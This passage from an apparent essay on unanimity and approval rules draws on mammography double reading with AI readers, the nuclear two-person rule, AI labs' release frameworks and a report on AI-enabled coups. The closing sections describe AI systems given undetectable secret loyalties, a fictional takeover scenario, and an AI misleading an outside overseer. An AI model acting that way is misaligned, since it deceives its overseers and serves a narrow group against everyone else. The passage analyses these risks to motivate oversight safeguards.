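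The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police following a suspect through a station may not have time to find a second qualified person. But a false match in these uses can lead to an arrest or deportation, so the exception could remove the second check where a wrongful approval does the most harm.

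These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments published that July moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. There can therefore be no evidence yet of how the requirement works in practice.

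### Two readers for each mammogram

Many European breast screening programs have long had two people judge every mammogram. For many scans, biopsies and later diagnoses then show which of the two was right.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how this *double reading* works at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists read each scan without knowing each other's opinion. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets the all-clear. If either does, two radiologists (not always the same two) discuss the scan and decide whether to call her back for more tests.

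Giving an all-clear is like approving a change to the payment software, since both declare something safe. An all-clear at the first stage requires every reader to agree, so one reader's concern is enough to prevent it. But that concern only leads to a discussion, which can still end in an all-clear, so a lone doubter has less power here than under the engineers' rule.

Programs differ in how much weight a single concern carries after the discussion. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) describes a Dutch program that called a woman back if at least one radiologist still wanted it after discussion. Recalling every woman whom either radiologist had flagged would have meant 1,473 recalls among about 106,000 scans. Discussion removed only 25 of these, and one of the 25 women had cancer. In Stockholm, discussion removed 60% of the cases that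 the two radiologists had flagged. The Dutch radiologists initially flagged far fewer scans, and the second could see the first one's opinion, so they had less to disagree about.

A second radiologist reading the same scans finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* compared recalls by the first radiologist alone with recalls by two radiologists reading independently. Among 99,013 scans, the second radiologist found 82 cancers in addition to the first's 616, and raised 530 false alarms in addition to the first's 2,312. Screening programs accept the extra false alarms because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test.

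Reviewers sometimes dismiss valid concerns after discussing them. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies in which women whose scans were cleared after discussion developed more cancers before their next screening than women whose scans both readers had cleared without discussion. This gives the engineers a reason to monitor a change more closely if someone doubted it, even when discussion seemed to resolve the doubt.

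### When an AI system is one of the readers

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, Dembrower and colleagues added an AI system as a third reader of 55,581 women's scans. All three readings were independent, and a concern from any reader led to a discussion between two radiologists, who could then see the AI system's scores. This let the researchers work out what each combination of readers would have found:

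| Readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI system would have found 11 more cancers with 73 fewer recalls. Subtracting one row from another also gives the outcomes when only the AI or only the radiologists were concerned:

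| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the AI | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Only one or both radiologists | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 |

The radiologists were over six times as likely to recall a woman when a colleague raised the concern than when the AI system did. Yet 22% of the women they recalled because of the AI system alone had cancer, compared with 2.7% of those recalled because of a colleague alone. The radiologists may have picked out the clearest of the AI system's warnings, and nobody tested the 1,811 women whose warnings they dismissed. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists tended to dismiss the AI system's warnings because they knew that two colleagues had already looked at the scan and found nothing.

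AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of the trial that divided the cases by who had flagged the scan. When both radiologists flagged a scan and the AI system didn't, 57% of the women were recalled, and 2.5% of those had cancer. When the AI system and only one radiologist flagged it, 39% were recalled, and 25% of those had cancer. Agreement between two radiologists was therefore much weaker evidence of cancer than agreement between one radiologist and the AI system, perhaps because people with the same training are misled by the same harmless shadows. However, the doctors knew the AI system's opinion by the time women were recalled, and may have searched harder where it had raised a concern.

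German radiologists took an AI system's alerts more seriously when it issued fewer of them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software that alerted radiologists when they had called a scan normal but the AI system rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. In the same group, 8,032 scans that the AI system had labeled normal went to discussion anyway, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses that would have been missed if radiologists had relied on the label.

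Screening with this software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was about the same. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between the two groups of women.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results from adding an AI system to double reading at another German screening unit. Among 15,356 women, the AI system found 10 cancers that both radiologists had missed. Of the 115 cancers found in all, it missed 13, including four of an aggressive type. Its warnings alone led to 861 extra discussions and 149 extra recalls, about 15 recalls for each extra cancer.

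An AI system's score can also determine how many people review a case. The MASAI trial in Sweden (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the system scored each scan. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others. Radiologists were also instructed to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the warning was obviously false.

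Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the other group, with 772 and 765 false alarms respectively. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two years of follow-up. Screening had caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the other. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76).

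The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from sending risky scans to a second reader, because the AI system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It does show that the number of human approvals can be reduced without making decisions worse if the second person focuses on the riskiest cases. This supports reserving the engineers' unanimity rule for a short list of serious decisions, as long as the AI system doesn't draw up the list.

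Disagreement also takes up experts' time. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) examined scans from 50,000 British women. It found that one radiologist and an AI system were not meaningfully less accurate than two radiologists once another reader had settled the disagreements. But disagreements that needed a third expert were more common when one reader was an AI system, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*.

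The engineers could adopt a gentler rule like the one in breast screening, where one objection would always trigger another test but would not permanently block a change. This would keep most of the benefit of a lone doubter's correct objections while reducing the harm from mistaken ones. It works in screening because a recall leads to tests that usually settle the question. If the engineers have no such test, they will have to rely on one another's opinions, and the pressure on the doubter will return.

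### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US military does not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. Air Force rules require at least two authorized people to be present. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized, which makes the rule a form of informed agreement.

The best-known example is the launch of a Minuteman missile. Two officers in an underground launch center each check that an order is authentic, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate. An immediate launch also requires a crew in a second launch center to do the same.

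The rule guards against one person who is disloyal, unstable or mistaken. Suppose that one officer in 10,000 would launch a missile without orders if he could. If officers were paired at random and acted independently, both would be willing in only one pair in 100 million. But if one pair in a million conspired, conspiracies would account for nearly all of the remaining risk. Requiring a second launch center makes conspiracy harder, because the conspirators would have to recruit people they don't work beside.

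The officers confirm that a launch order is genuine, but they do not vote on whether it is wise. The president can give the order without anyone else's consent. In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for launch duty, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. A two-person rule for the officers who carry out an order therefore gives no protection against a president's bad decision.

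There is little evidence about how well the rule works. No unauthorized launch of an American nuclear missile is publicly known, but the military also uses coded locks and screens its personnel, and perhaps few people have ever wanted to try. Much of the record is secret, and nobody could suspend the rule to test its effect.

Some failures of related safeguards are publicly known. In August 2007, Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours, although several people should have checked what the missiles carried. In 2014, the Air Force implicated more than 90 launch officers in Montana in cheating on proficiency tests or failing to report it. The officers were supposed to watch one another, but they shared an interest in high scores.

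The most famous story of an officer refusing to approve a nuclear launch comes from the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. American ships dropped practice depth charges near the submarine, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, then calmed down after talking with two other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov. Popular accounts describe a formal vote in which all three had to agree and only Arkhipov refused. Orlov's recollection supports the value of having to consult somebody, but it is weaker evidence that a veto prevented a launch.

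### Who approves the release of an AI model

Leading AI companies publish frameworks for deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. The 2025 versions from three of these companies gave the decision to executives or internal committees, and none required a group of safety experts to be unanimous. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may assign the decision differently.

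Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommended what safeguards a model needed. These experts had studied the model most closely but had no veto. The chief executive or a chosen delegate made the decision and could reject the group's advice. The board of directors could reverse that decision, and OpenAI had said in 2024 that the board's safety committee could delay a release.

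Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 came closer to a unanimity rule. It gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together, and they had to tell the board and a trust that helps choose its members what they had decided before going ahead. If the two executives had to agree, each had a veto. But two executives of one company are likely to work to the same launch date, rely on much of the same evidence and both have a financial stake in the outcome.

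Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 required that, before general release of a model that had reached certain dangerous capabilities, a suitable governance body find the case for its safety adequate. The framework listed several internal councils that might review such cases but did not specify how their members should vote. If a council decides by consensus, any member could in practice be able to block approval, as under a unanimity rule, or the most senior member could make the decision.

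These rules also work only if people bring decisions to the right body before acting on them. In 2024, a former OpenAI researcher told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI.

### A group united by its own interests

Overseers may approve a proposal they fully understand, even if it is bad for everybody else, because it is good for all of them. For example, five executives who would all gain from keeping a powerful AI system to themselves may approve the plan unanimously, with full information and no pressure. Secret ballots and independent evidence would not prevent this, because all five want the plan.

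The extreme case is a seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organization Forethought, argues that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to take over a state. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom might refuse, so a large number of people have in effect had a partial veto. If AI systems that obey only a few leaders replace those people, that veto disappears, whatever voting rule the leaders use among themselves.

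Forethought describes two other dangers. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that the systems seem to serve an institution while working for someone else. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for their own use, including strategy, persuasion and hacking. In one fictional scenario, without a vote by anyone else, the head of a government AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to make every later system secretly loyal to him. By the time the army uses those systems, no test can reveal the loyalty.

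Forethought said in April 2025 that this forecast depended on AI systems far more capable than those of the time. It also expected public scrutiny and pressure for AI systems to follow the law. The main uncertainty is whether leaders could overcome that pressure, and Forethought thinks they are most likely to do so in a war or another emergency. The narrower point about voting doesn't depend on the forecast, because the launch officers in Montana already had a shared reason not to report one another.

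Most of Forethought's remedies involve people outside the group. It recommends that independent teams test AI systems and audit them for secret loyalties, that companies share their most capable systems with several independent parties, and that governments develop the expertise to oversee AI. It also recommends security measures that work even against a company's senior executives, and rules that prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A determined leader might remove some of these safeguards, but not those that other institutions control.

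A company could bring some of this independence into its own approvals by giving an outsider a vote under the unanimity rule. She could block a plan that served only the insiders, though she might also block a good one for reasons of her own. Her veto would offer little protection if the insiders could dismiss her, or if everything she knew came from them and their AI system, which might have a secret loyalty and mislead her. A veto over new proposals also cannot stop systems the insiders are already running, so she would need some power over those too, such as the right to start a shutdown. Critch and Krueger suggest giving that right to each member of a diverse committee.
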